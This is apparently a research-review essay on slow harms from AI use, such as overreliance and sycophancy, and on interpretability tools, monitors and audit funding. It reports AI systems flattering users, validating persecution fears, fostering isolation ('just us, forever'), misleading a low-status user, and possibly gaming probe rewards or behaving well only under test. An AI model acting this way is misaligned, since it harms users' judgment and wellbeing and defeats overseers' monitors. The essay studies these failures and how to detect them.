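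Regulators are starting to address dependence by regulating product design. In February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok for addictive design under the Digital Services Act, and in March a US jury found Meta and YouTube negligent on similar grounds, according to CFG. Both cases concern social media, while China's 2026 rules cover human-like AI services and go further. They include mental-health risk assessments, time limits and reminders that interrupt use, though Chalkidis and Søgaard find their exact scope unclear. Time limits are easy to check, but an hour spent asking for answers may affect a person very differently from an hour spent asking for explanations.

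CFG illustrates the remaining gap with Sophie, an invented 14-year-old. Her social media feed keeps showing posts about self-harm because she lingers on them, and her AI companion agrees with whatever she says. The EU has rules on misused data, harmful content, prohibited techniques and defective products, but each covers one part of the problem, and no authority is responsible for how the parts combine.

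### Double counting

Many of the 1,725 entries in the MIT repository describe the same risk in different words, so their number mostly reflects what authors choose to write about. The subdomains also overlap. The definition of overreliance includes the statement that it "can compromise autonomy", and autonomy is the subject of the next subdomain. A risk manager who scored each subdomain and added up the scores would count some harms twice.

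Separating causes from outcomes removes much of this problem. Overreliance, for example, is a behavior, and loss of agency is one possible result. A list could record each outcome once and link it to several causes. But those links require evidence of how the causes produce the outcome, which is the weakest part of the evidence on slow harms.

### Ranking slow harms

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, overreliance ranked eighth of 24 risks when experts named their three greatest concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity. Experts rated severity only in their own fields, so different people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap.

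The rating scale may explain more of it. Experts spread 100 points across five levels of severity, which the study defined for ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. None of the ten areas was loss of skill or judgment. The study concedes that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching a given level of severity than a gradual social change doing so.

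The experts also looked only five years ahead. Suppose that each year delegation causes 1% of the remaining unaffected users to permanently lose an important ability. After five years, 4.9% would have lost it, and after 20 years, 18%. If people instead recovered within a year, the share would stay at about 1%. Nobody can rank such a harm without knowing whether it is reversible, and nobody knows this about habitual delegation.

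CFG adds that a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. If 2% of users each suffer an effect of one standard deviation and everyone else is unharmed, the average effect is 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This is a good reason to study vulnerable groups separately, but it isn't evidence that such harm exists, because a trivial effect on everyone could produce the same average.

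### When people choose to rely on AI

A retired teacher might compare her investment record with an AI's, hand over all her financial decisions and stop following the markets. Whether this belongs on a list of harms depends on what autonomy is.

She seems autonomous at first by Bengio and colleagues' definition, because she acts on her own values and can change her mind. But her competence will probably decline, and they regard competence as the basis of the rest. Under the definition of disempowerment that researchers applied to Claude conversations, she has lost nothing as long as her beliefs are accurate and her investments fit her values. CFG places more weight on exercising one's abilities, so by its standard she may be losing something even if her investments do well.

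Philosophers have a similar disagreement about autonomy. On procedural accounts, a choice is autonomous if the person reached it in the right way, whatever she chose. On substantive accounts, some choices can't be autonomous however carefully she made them, possibly including the choice to give up her independence for good.

The disagreement has practical consequences. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest time limits that users can't override, mainly to protect vulnerable people such as teenagers who use chatbots heavily. Such a limit would also overrule the teacher's considered decision. Bengio and colleagues point out that people often delegate because it is practical, so making them work without AI could deprive them of benefits.

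Under CFG's test, influence is acceptable only if people can, in principle, notice it, judge it against their goals and contest it. The teacher can do this today, but in five years she may no longer understand the reports well enough to see that the AI is taking risks she would have refused. As a compromise based on this test, an entry could leave out reliance that people chose knowingly and can still reverse, provided that someone checks again later. The entry would still cover a twelve-year-old who has a chatbot do all her writing, because she can't judge the value of an ability she has never had.

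## Finding the causes of harmful influence inside the model

Developers can reduce a harm such as overreliance more easily if they know what in the model produces the behaviour that leads to it. Much of the research on this has focused on what models infer about the people they talk to, because a model can't tailor a reply to someone without inferring something about them.

### What a model represents about its user

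In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked inside Llama-2-Chat 13B for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users who had a given trait. They added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation, then trained probes to identify the trait from the activation at that sentence's last token. The best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time on conversations they had not seen.

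The researchers also trained probes at the end of the user's last message and used their directions to change the trait. They added a multiple of the direction to the residual stream in ten layers while the model answered 30 questions per trait. They then gave GPT-4 two answers to each question, produced with opposite values of the trait, and it identified which was which on 93 to 100% of the questions, where guessing would give about 50%. In one example, Llama first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, its answer stated that there were no direct flights, which would have misled a traveller without any hint of why.

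Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, questions what the reading probes show. Garg trained a simple classifier on short sequences of text from the same conversations, without any activations, and it reached 92 to 98%. Every reading probe was within its margin of error. Garg calls the text classifier's score the floor and measures how much of the remaining room a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

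With an invented floor of 0.96, a probe score of 0.97 and a ceiling of 1, the probe closes 0.01 / 0.04, or 25%, of the gap between floor and ceiling, which amounts to one conversation in 100. The imaginary users revealed their traits in what they wrote, so the accuracies don't show whether Llama represents those traits. This criticism doesn't apply to the steering results, which show that Llama has directions that change its answers as if the user had a certain trait, though not that it infers the trait in ordinary chats.

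Asking the model about its user can also give misleading results. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that Llama and OLMo, another open model, miscalculated the birth years of users who were children, so their answers pointed to teenagers. The error may have been in the arithmetic rather than in what the models had inferred. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract such inferences from activations, which worked better than direct questioning. The decoders also predicted how a model would behave after targeted changes to its internal states. The researchers worry, among other things, that a model could infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude confirmed users' theories of persecution, but transcripts alone can't show whether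 such an inference was the cause.

Unlike probes, natural language autoencoders don't need a list of traits chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions these autoencoders produce include traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context reveals them. In the conversation where Claude Opus 4.6 switched to Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. An auditor looking only for age and gender would have missed this. The descriptions also invent details, so an auditor would still have to check this interpretation by other means.

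### Persona vectors

A harmful reply may also come from the character the model is playing. A persona vector is a direction in activation space for a character trait of the model, such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how researchers extract one:

1. They describe the trait in words, and a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one meant to bring the trait out and one meant to suppress it.
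2. The model under study writes responses under both kinds of prompt.
3. The researchers average the residual-stream activations over each response's tokens at a chosen layer.
4. They subtract the mean for the suppressed responses from the mean for the responses that show the trait.

v = mean(a, trait) − mean(a, no trait)

They keep the vector from the layer where it steers the model most strongly.

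Suppose the flattering responses average (5, 6) and the candid ones (2, 2). The vector is then (3, 4), which has length 5. To monitor the model, researchers measure how far the activation at the last token of the prompt points along this vector:

projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖

An activation of (4, 3) gives (12 + 12) / 5 = 4.8, and (2, 1) gives 2. The first reply is likely to be more sycophantic, and the developer knows this before the model has written a word of it. Steering uses the same vector:

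h ← h + αv

With α = −0.5, the activation (4, 3) becomes (2.5, 1), and its projection falls from 4.8 to 2.3. A positive α raises the projection. As researchers increase α, a model's replies go from mildly agreeable to absurdly flattering, although very large values may weaken the effect.

Developers can also use the vectors during training to screen out examples likely to push the model towards a trait. More surprisingly, they can add the unwanted vector while the model trains, so that the model doesn't have to shift as far in that direction to fit the data.

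The subtraction picks up everything that differs between the two sets of responses. If the flattering ones are also longer or warmer, the vector will partly represent length or warmth, and steering against flattery will change those too.

In a related experiment on emotional dependence described in the textbook, Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for more than 275 characters, such as an engineer and a trickster. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's default assistant, and the researchers called the direction that captures this difference the Assistant Axis. As Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in distress, its activations drifted away from the assistant end of the axis. By turn 16, the user wanted to talk to nobody else, and the model answered, "I want it to be just us, forever."

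The researchers then capped the drift by adjusting any activation whose projection on the axis fell below a threshold, adding just enough of the axis to reach it. If the projection was 2 and the threshold 3, they added 1. With the cap in place, the model told the user that isolation was unhealthy. The drift is therefore a plausible internal cause of a reply that could deepen someone's dependence. Because the user was simulated, the experiment can't show how a lonely person would have responded to either version.

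### Emotion vectors and the price of less warmth

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations from its stories and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied a lot in emotionally neutral text. To check that the vectors responded to meaning, they changed only the number of milligrams in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, and the vector readings changed with the dose.

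The vectors affect behaviour. When researchers steered with the "blissful" vector on the description of an activity, Claude's preference for that activity rose by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, enough to turn an even choice into a 77% preference under the standard Elo formula. Steering with the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points.

The vectors for happy, loving and calm also promoted sycophancy, and suppressing them made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. In the *Science* experiments on flattering advice, a warm style made no significant difference to people's judgments, so a colder tone could make a model unpleasant without removing what misleads people. A developer would have to check whether steering had changed the advice itself.

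Some of Claude's sympathetic response forms before the reply. The "loving" vector was active just before Claude answered each of the researchers' 12 test messages, which ranged from a baby's first steps to a break-in. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* similarly reports that, after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, words for empathy appeared in the Jacobian lens while the model was still reading the user's message. Neither finding implies that Claude feels anything.

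### Several mechanisms under one name

Researchers have strong evidence that particular internal states cause sycophancy on factual questions. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) used activation patching to copy activations between a model's run on a plain question and its run on a version that included the user's opinion. Copying the plain question's activation into the opinion run at one late layer reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. Copying in the opposite direction raised it to 47%.

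A fix for one kind of sycophancy may leave others untouched. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattering praise have separate representations inside the model, and that each can be changed independently. A model that stops agreeing with false claims may therefore still praise bad poems. The cause can also vary with the situation. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), flattery from the user and pressure from a group shifted different internal directions, and moral framing consistently reduced sycophancy.

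Researchers can sometimes tell two behaviours apart inside a model without being able to control them separately. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) distinguished sycophantic from factual agreement in the activations, but the steering direction it tested did not appear to affect one more than the other. A developer who used that direction to reduce sycophancy might also make the model disagree more often with people who are right.

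To find the components responsible for sycophancy, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained probes on different parts of the model and steered it with the directions they found. In a review of work on attention heads, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) argues that predicting and reducing sycophancy does not establish its full mechanism. It also warns that heads found by comparing correct with incorrect opinions may track whether a statement is true rather than what the user thinks.

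### From a flattering answer to a possible monitor

Suppose a user writes that they felt left out when a friend didn't invite them to her wedding. The model replies that their hurt is justified and the friend behaved badly, although it has no information about the friend's reasons.

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible cause in what models assume users want. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B what the writer of this message probably wanted, its top guess, at 50%, was that the writer was hurt and seeking validation. "Seeking validation" was also the most common two-word phrase in models' guesses about people asking for personal advice.

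A guess written on request may not match the computation behind the original reply. The researchers therefore had models score nine such assumptions from 0 to 1 and trained probes to predict the scores from the models' activations. For Llama 70B, the probes explained 64% of the variation on average, and 91% for the assumption that the user wanted emotional support. Garg's objection is relevant here, because the wording of a message about a painful snub reveals much about whether the user wants support. However, probes trained on one set of advice questions worked almost as well on the other datasets, which makes it less likely that they had learned only the style of one source.

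To test causation, researchers steered the model along the probes' directions as it wrote. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on validation, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's framing. Weakening assumptions such as "the user wants validation" made replies less validating and less evasive. The effect on framing was small and came from strengthening the assumptions that the user wanted information or practical help. In the wedding case, the model might therefore offer less comfort but still accept that the friend was at fault.

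The side effects were modest. A reward model's rating of overall quality fell by at most 0.008, or about 10%, in the range the researchers used. Steering directly against sycophancy reduced it by a similar amount but lowered the rating by up to 0.03, more than 50%. Reward models may rate flattery highly, but that would affect both methods, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Unexpectedly, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made replies more evasive. Steering also did little for factual sycophancy or for false beliefs about cancer, perhaps because it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

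Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some other internal state could cause both the assumption and the flattery, or that the directions may capture related features of the wording. A developer would want to steer the model with random directions of the same size for comparison, and to test messages from people who deserve reassurance.

A monitor could then flag a conversation if the "wants validation" score was high even though the user had asked for an assessment. It would generate a second reply only for flagged conversations, after weakening the model's assumption that the user wants validation. If both replies judged the friend the same way, the assumption had probably affected only the tone. If the verdict changed, the first reply would need review. This design is hypothetical, and a team would have to measure its false alarms before relying on it.

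Some evidence suggests that the scores are worth watching over time. Cheng and colleagues examined eight real transcripts, each over 500 turns, from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm during delusional conversations with AI. The assumptions linked to sycophancy grew stronger as the conversations went on when GPT-4o and Gemini scored the transcripts, but weaker when Llama 70B did. All six people had been harmed, so the transcripts can't show how often the scores also rise in harmless conversations.

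The researchers suspect that models make these assumptions because they learned from conversations between people. For messages that implicitly sought validation, participants chose emotional support or reassurance 94% of the time when the message was to a person, and 58% when it was to an AI. But some of this gap may come from the fact that one group judged what somebody else was seeking, while the other imagined asking the question themselves and said what they would expect.

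### Less is known about persuasion and manipulation

Studies of what happens inside a model when it changes someone's mind are much rarer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* mentions attention heads that become biased when a model retrieves an answer in a persuasion setting, but this concerns the model's answer, not a person's beliefs.

The Jacobian lens found "manipulation" among Claude's unspoken words in safety tests, but in the blackmail test the potential victim was not the user. The word is also ambiguous, because a model might represent manipulation when it is considering manipulating someone or when it suspects that someone is manipulating it, as Opus 4.6 apparently did in that test. A monitor that searched only for the word could not distinguish the two cases.

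The manipulation experiments with Gemini 3 Pro did not measure the internal states that produced the model's messages. Recording the model's activations in such a trial would let researchers test whether any of them help predict who changes their mind, beyond what the text of the messages predicts.

### The same computation, two different users

Two people could send the same message about the wedding to a model with no memory of either, and it would run the same computation and give both the same flattering reply. One might show it to a sister, laugh at it and phone the friend. The other might start asking the model about every disagreement and, a year later, no longer trust their own judgment.

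No improvement in interpretability could distinguish these two people on the basis of that first reply. Suppose 1,000 people receive it and 100 of them later lose some independence. A monitor that uses only the model's activations must classify all 1,000 cases the same way. Flagging them all would produce 900 false alarms, and flagging none would miss all 100 people who lost some independence.

These users differ partly in how they think. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that sycophantic replies more strongly affect people who see AI as more objective. Later conversations may provide clues, such as a message saying that the user can't decide anything alone, and a model with memory could represent that. But the model's input doesn't include the user's phone call to a friend or a good decision the user makes without the model.

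Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed 19 people the traits that probes detected inside the model and let them correct the model. Participants valued seeing the traits, noticed biased answers and felt more in control. However, most were students or researchers, and feeling more in control doesn't necessarily mean their judgment improved.

A more direct test would randomly assign people to either the ordinary model or one with a weakened validation assumption, then compare how well each group handles new conflicts without AI some months later. If the second group received less flattery but handled conflicts no better, the developer would have fixed the model's behaviour without reducing the harm.

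## What the work costs and who pays for it

To run a trial comparing an ordinary model with one steered away from flattery, researchers need a model whose activations they can change, processors to run it, people who can find the direction in those activations that corresponds to flattery, and hundreds of participants who will come back for months. They can buy some of these but need a company's permission for the rest.

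### Access, staff and usage data

Anyone can download an open model such as Gemma or Llama and read its activations, but finding out where a behaviour came from usually takes more than the finished model. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit institute, describes how Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour back to training using the tools and materials that Ai2 publishes, along with its models, for the later stages of training.

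Outsiders who want to study closed models depend on an invitation from the developer. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which offer some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, training data and source code. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo, for example, can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

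Skilled staff are expensive too. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or two person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that would cost $600,000, excluding computing.

Usage data is harder to get. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations relied on Anthropic's own records. Some collections of chats are public, and kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* lists one, WildChat-1M, among the training data for a small natural language autoencoder (NLA). But these collections can't show what happened to the people who wrote the chats.

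### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, shows how much storage and training it can take to build tools for a whole family of models. It provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3 models of five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

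The numbers are so large because each tool reads one place in one layer of one model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 networks per layer. Twelve are standard sparse autoencoders, one for each combination of three places in the layer, two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity, and the other eight are transcoders. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, which makes 62 × 20 = 1,240 networks. Each also has a version for the chat-trained model, which doubles the total to 2,480. This total excludes the four smaller models, the biggest dictionaries and all the tools that span several layers.

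DeepMind had already built a suite of dictionaries for Gemma 2, but a dictionary trained on one model's activations doesn't fit another's, so the team had to train new ones for Gemma 3. It saved some work by adapting the base models' dictionaries for the chat models.

Tools that follow a computation across layers cost even more. In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer's features can write to that layer and every later one, so a model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices. The 26-layer Gemma 3 1B needs 351, and the 62-layer model would need 1,953, each of them larger. McDougall and colleagues used specialised software to keep the number of calculations from growing as fast as the number of matrices, but the parameters still have to be stored. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

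McDougall and colleagues give neither the total computing power nor a price. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) reported using about 15% of the computing power that went into training Gemma 2 9B, and saving about 20 pebibytes of activations. That is enough for a rough estimate. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, and Gemma 2 9B learned from 8 trillion tokens:

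0.15 × 6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²² operations

An H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 45,000 hours for this. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost around $110,000. Google uses its own chips, and dictionary training may use them less efficiently, so the true cost could be several times higher.

Storage may cost more than the calculations. Gemma Scope 2 stored 110 petabytes of activations, about five times as much data as its predecessor. Keeping all of it for a month would cost $2.2 million at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, but a team can delete activations once it has trained on them and may never hold them all at once.

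### A small natural language autoencoder

An NLA needs two language models but no such archive. For Gemma 3 27B, kitft's *NLA Models* lists a verbalizer of 27 billion parameters and a reconstructor of 19 billion. Together they are much larger than the model they describe, and they cover only one of its layers.

Anthropic gives away the software for training NLAs. The software's documentation refers to H100-class processors. Training also uses Anthropic's paid interface, because Claude writes the guesses that the verbalizer first learns from. There seems to be no published price for a complete run. The table's figure for a small run is based on an assumed eight processors running for three days, at the same $2.50 an hour used for the other tools.

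| Tool | Processor hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rough Jacobian lens for a model with 397 billion parameters | 8 | $20 |
| Cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B | 136 | $340 |
| NLA for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model (assumed run) | 576 | $1,440, plus fees for Claude |
| First Gemma Scope (estimate above) | 45,000 | $110,000 |

The first two rows use running times reported by researchers. No row includes salaries or failed attempts, which could easily exceed the processor costs of the small projects. Still, a university laboratory can afford the projects in the first three rows. Gemma Scope covers every layer of its models, so its cost isn't fairly comparable to that of a single NLA. But that cost shows why outsiders rely on companies to publish complete sets.

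Using an NLA can cost more than training one. A description may be about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 1,000-token reply could require generating half a million tokens. Neuronpedia, which hosts two large NLAs for free, allows each user 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. That is plenty for studying a suspicious transcript but far too little for monitoring everything a popular chatbot writes, so a company would have to choose which tokens to read.

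### What long studies of people would cost

If a year-long trial of skill loss paid each of its about 780 participants $40 for every monthly test, the payments would total about $374,000.

The trial's cost depends heavily on what researchers are looking for. If half of the group without AI used it anyway, the trial would need about 3,200 people and $1.5 million. If the average effect came from serious harm to only 2% of users, detecting it would require 78,000 people and $37 million. Researchers could avoid much of the $37 million by recruiting the people most likely to be vulnerable, if they knew who those people were. Staff and replacements for people who drop out would add to these sums.

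More processors would not shorten these trials either. Researchers can train a new dictionary within weeks of a model's release, but by the end of a one-year study, its participants may be using a different model.

### Amodei's appeal and the 2027 goal

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more investment in the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, and invited academics and neuroscientists to join, since much of the work doesn't need huge computing power. He wanted governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability tests, but not to require the tests yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He also wanted governments to restrict chip exports to China so that democracies could use part of their lead to work on understanding their models.

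Amodei's argument depends on timing. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, but expected interpretability to take five to ten years, or until about 2030 to 2035, to become a dependable way of diagnosing even very advanced models. Anthropic's nearer goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

The published results fall well short of that goal. Without the training data, even an auditor with an NLA found Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden motive at most 15% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, and the tools have helped explain several real faults, so the effort hasn't failed. But the models are also changing, and in September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote, in a comment quoted by Axios, that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as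 ones based on interpretability. Anthropic has until the end of 2027 at the latest, and no one can check whether it has succeeded until someone defines "most model problems".

Amodei also acknowledged a commercial motive. He wrote that Anthropic would try to gain an advantage from interpretability in industries that value explanations, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves. Fortune (2026), commenting on a later essay of his, similarly noted that much of Anthropic's safety work in general has also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which business customers want. This is a reason to expect companies to pay for some interpretability research without encouragement. They have less reason to pay for research that might show their products weaken people's skills.

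### Goodfire and its investors

Investors have put substantial sums into interpretability. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025, less than a year after its founding, from investors including Anthropic. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

OpenAI then considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. They explored a price at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't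 sell.

Goodfire now works inside OpenAI as one of the four assessors. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve training, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that sells its services to a developer is less able to judge that developer independently.

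None of these figures measures spending on safety research. A valuation is a price for shares, and OpenAI never paid the $5 billion. The $200 million that Goodfire raised also pays for work on genomics, robotics and other fields.

### Governments and foundations

Public commitments are smaller and harder to add up. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA, the defence research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, but set no budget for it. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had selected its first 60 projects.

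Among private funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research. Interpretability was one of many eligible subjects. In late 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for studies of AI and mental health.

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's two funding rounds | $200 million | Raised from investors |
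| US AI Action Plan | None given | Recommended |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | Announced; first grants awarded |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million | Planned |
| OpenAI's mental-health grants | Up to $2 million | Offered |

Recipients usually draw on a grant over a year or more, so money that has been awarded has not necessarily been spent. The categories also overlap, so adding OpenAI's safety donations to the UK fund would count £5.6 million twice.

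### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries tried to agree on where money for AI safety research should go. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which was published in July after a meeting in May. Singapore organised the meeting to drive public and private investment in safety research.

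Several of the priorities concern model internals. The contributors want evaluations that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and ways to verify oversight that companies have handed to other AI systems. For users, they want methods to measure and prevent sycophancy, monitoring that can identify vulnerable people, and real-world trials of effects on mental health. They want products released to the public gradually, as new drugs are. Such trials would produce much better evidence than short experiments. However, the contributors don't mention gradual loss of skill among the priorities for protecting users, and they don't give funding amounts or rank the areas.

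Many of the contributors work on AI safety, so their support for more research on it is unsurprising. But the document also argues against relying on research alone, because existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and better methods won't help unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. In such cases, enforcing a standard would do more good than funding more research.

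### Model internals compared with users' minds

There is no reliable total for spending in either field. AI companies don't usually publish the budgets of their interpretability teams, and public funds combine interpretability with other safety work. Research on users is scattered across psychology, education and medicine, where a study of chatbots may not be classified as AI research.

Goodfire's $200 million is 100 times what OpenAI offered for mental-health studies. That ratio exaggerates the gap, since it compares a whole company with one small grant programme and ignores what universities and health agencies spend. But Chalkidis and Søgaard's count of conference papers also suggests a gap.

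Cost doesn't explain the gap, since Goodfire's February funding round alone would cover participant payments for about 400 of the basic year-long trials. A more likely explanation is that investors can expect a return from tools that help companies build better models, while there is little money to be made from studying whether people retain skills such as doing fractions. If so, there is a stronger case for spending public and charitable money on research on users than on research that companies already want. The case is also strong for independent audits, because a developer gains little from paying for an unfavourable one.

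### Would simpler methods do better?

Critics of more spending on interpretability can point to DeepMind's own sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful prompts. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that a good suite of sparse autoencoders costs far more to train than a probe or a steering vector. They hope Gemma Scope 2 will help researchers find practical tasks on which to compare sparse autoencoders with simple methods. DeepMind therefore built the larger suite before anyone had settled whether such tools were worth the expense. McDougall and colleagues also write that they are less excited about basic research into new kinds of sparse autoencoder.

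Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* makes the opposite case. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering, and the problem came to light only after users complained. Goodfire argues that OpenAI's tests of outputs had given it little insight into what it was changing inside the model. The example is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI later acknowledged that it had no specific test for sycophancy before the release, and such a test would have cost little. Spending on interpretability is easier to justify where a model might behave well only because it recognises a test, or where nobody knows what fault to look for.

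This argument concerns how to spend the money more than how much to spend. Simple methods are cheap enough that funders can require every expensive project to include a comparison with them. Funders could also pay for contests between auditors with and without tools for examining a model's internals, though ambitious researchers would reply that a method may need years of development before it helps auditors win.

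### Could the knowledge speed up AI itself?

The other objection is that understanding models also helps companies to improve them. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes how Goodfire uses probes to supply rewards during reinforcement learning, so that signals inside the model guide its training. A probe that detects invented facts could make a model more honest this way, which would also make it more useful and easier to sell. Another risk is that a model trained on a probe's rewards may learn to produce the signal the probe rewards without behaving as intended, which would make the probe less useful as a monitor.

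The research does more good than harm only if it speeds up safety work more than AI capabilities, and nobody has measured either effect. A project that made reliable audits possible two years earlier and advanced capabilities by three months would still gain 21 months for safety, but one with those figures reversed would do harm.

Modest grants probably do limited harm, because they are small compared with total investment in AI. According to Casper and Mindermann, that investment is on course in 2026 to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies, which means more than $400 billion. Goodfire's $150 million funding round is less than 0.04% of that. The comparison isn't conclusive, since a small project can still produce an important idea, but it suggests that companies have plenty of other ways to improve their models, while an outside team trying to check a model's internals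 has few other sources of money. The objection therefore applies more to subsidies for training tools than to independent audits, and hardly at all to studies of the people who use AI.
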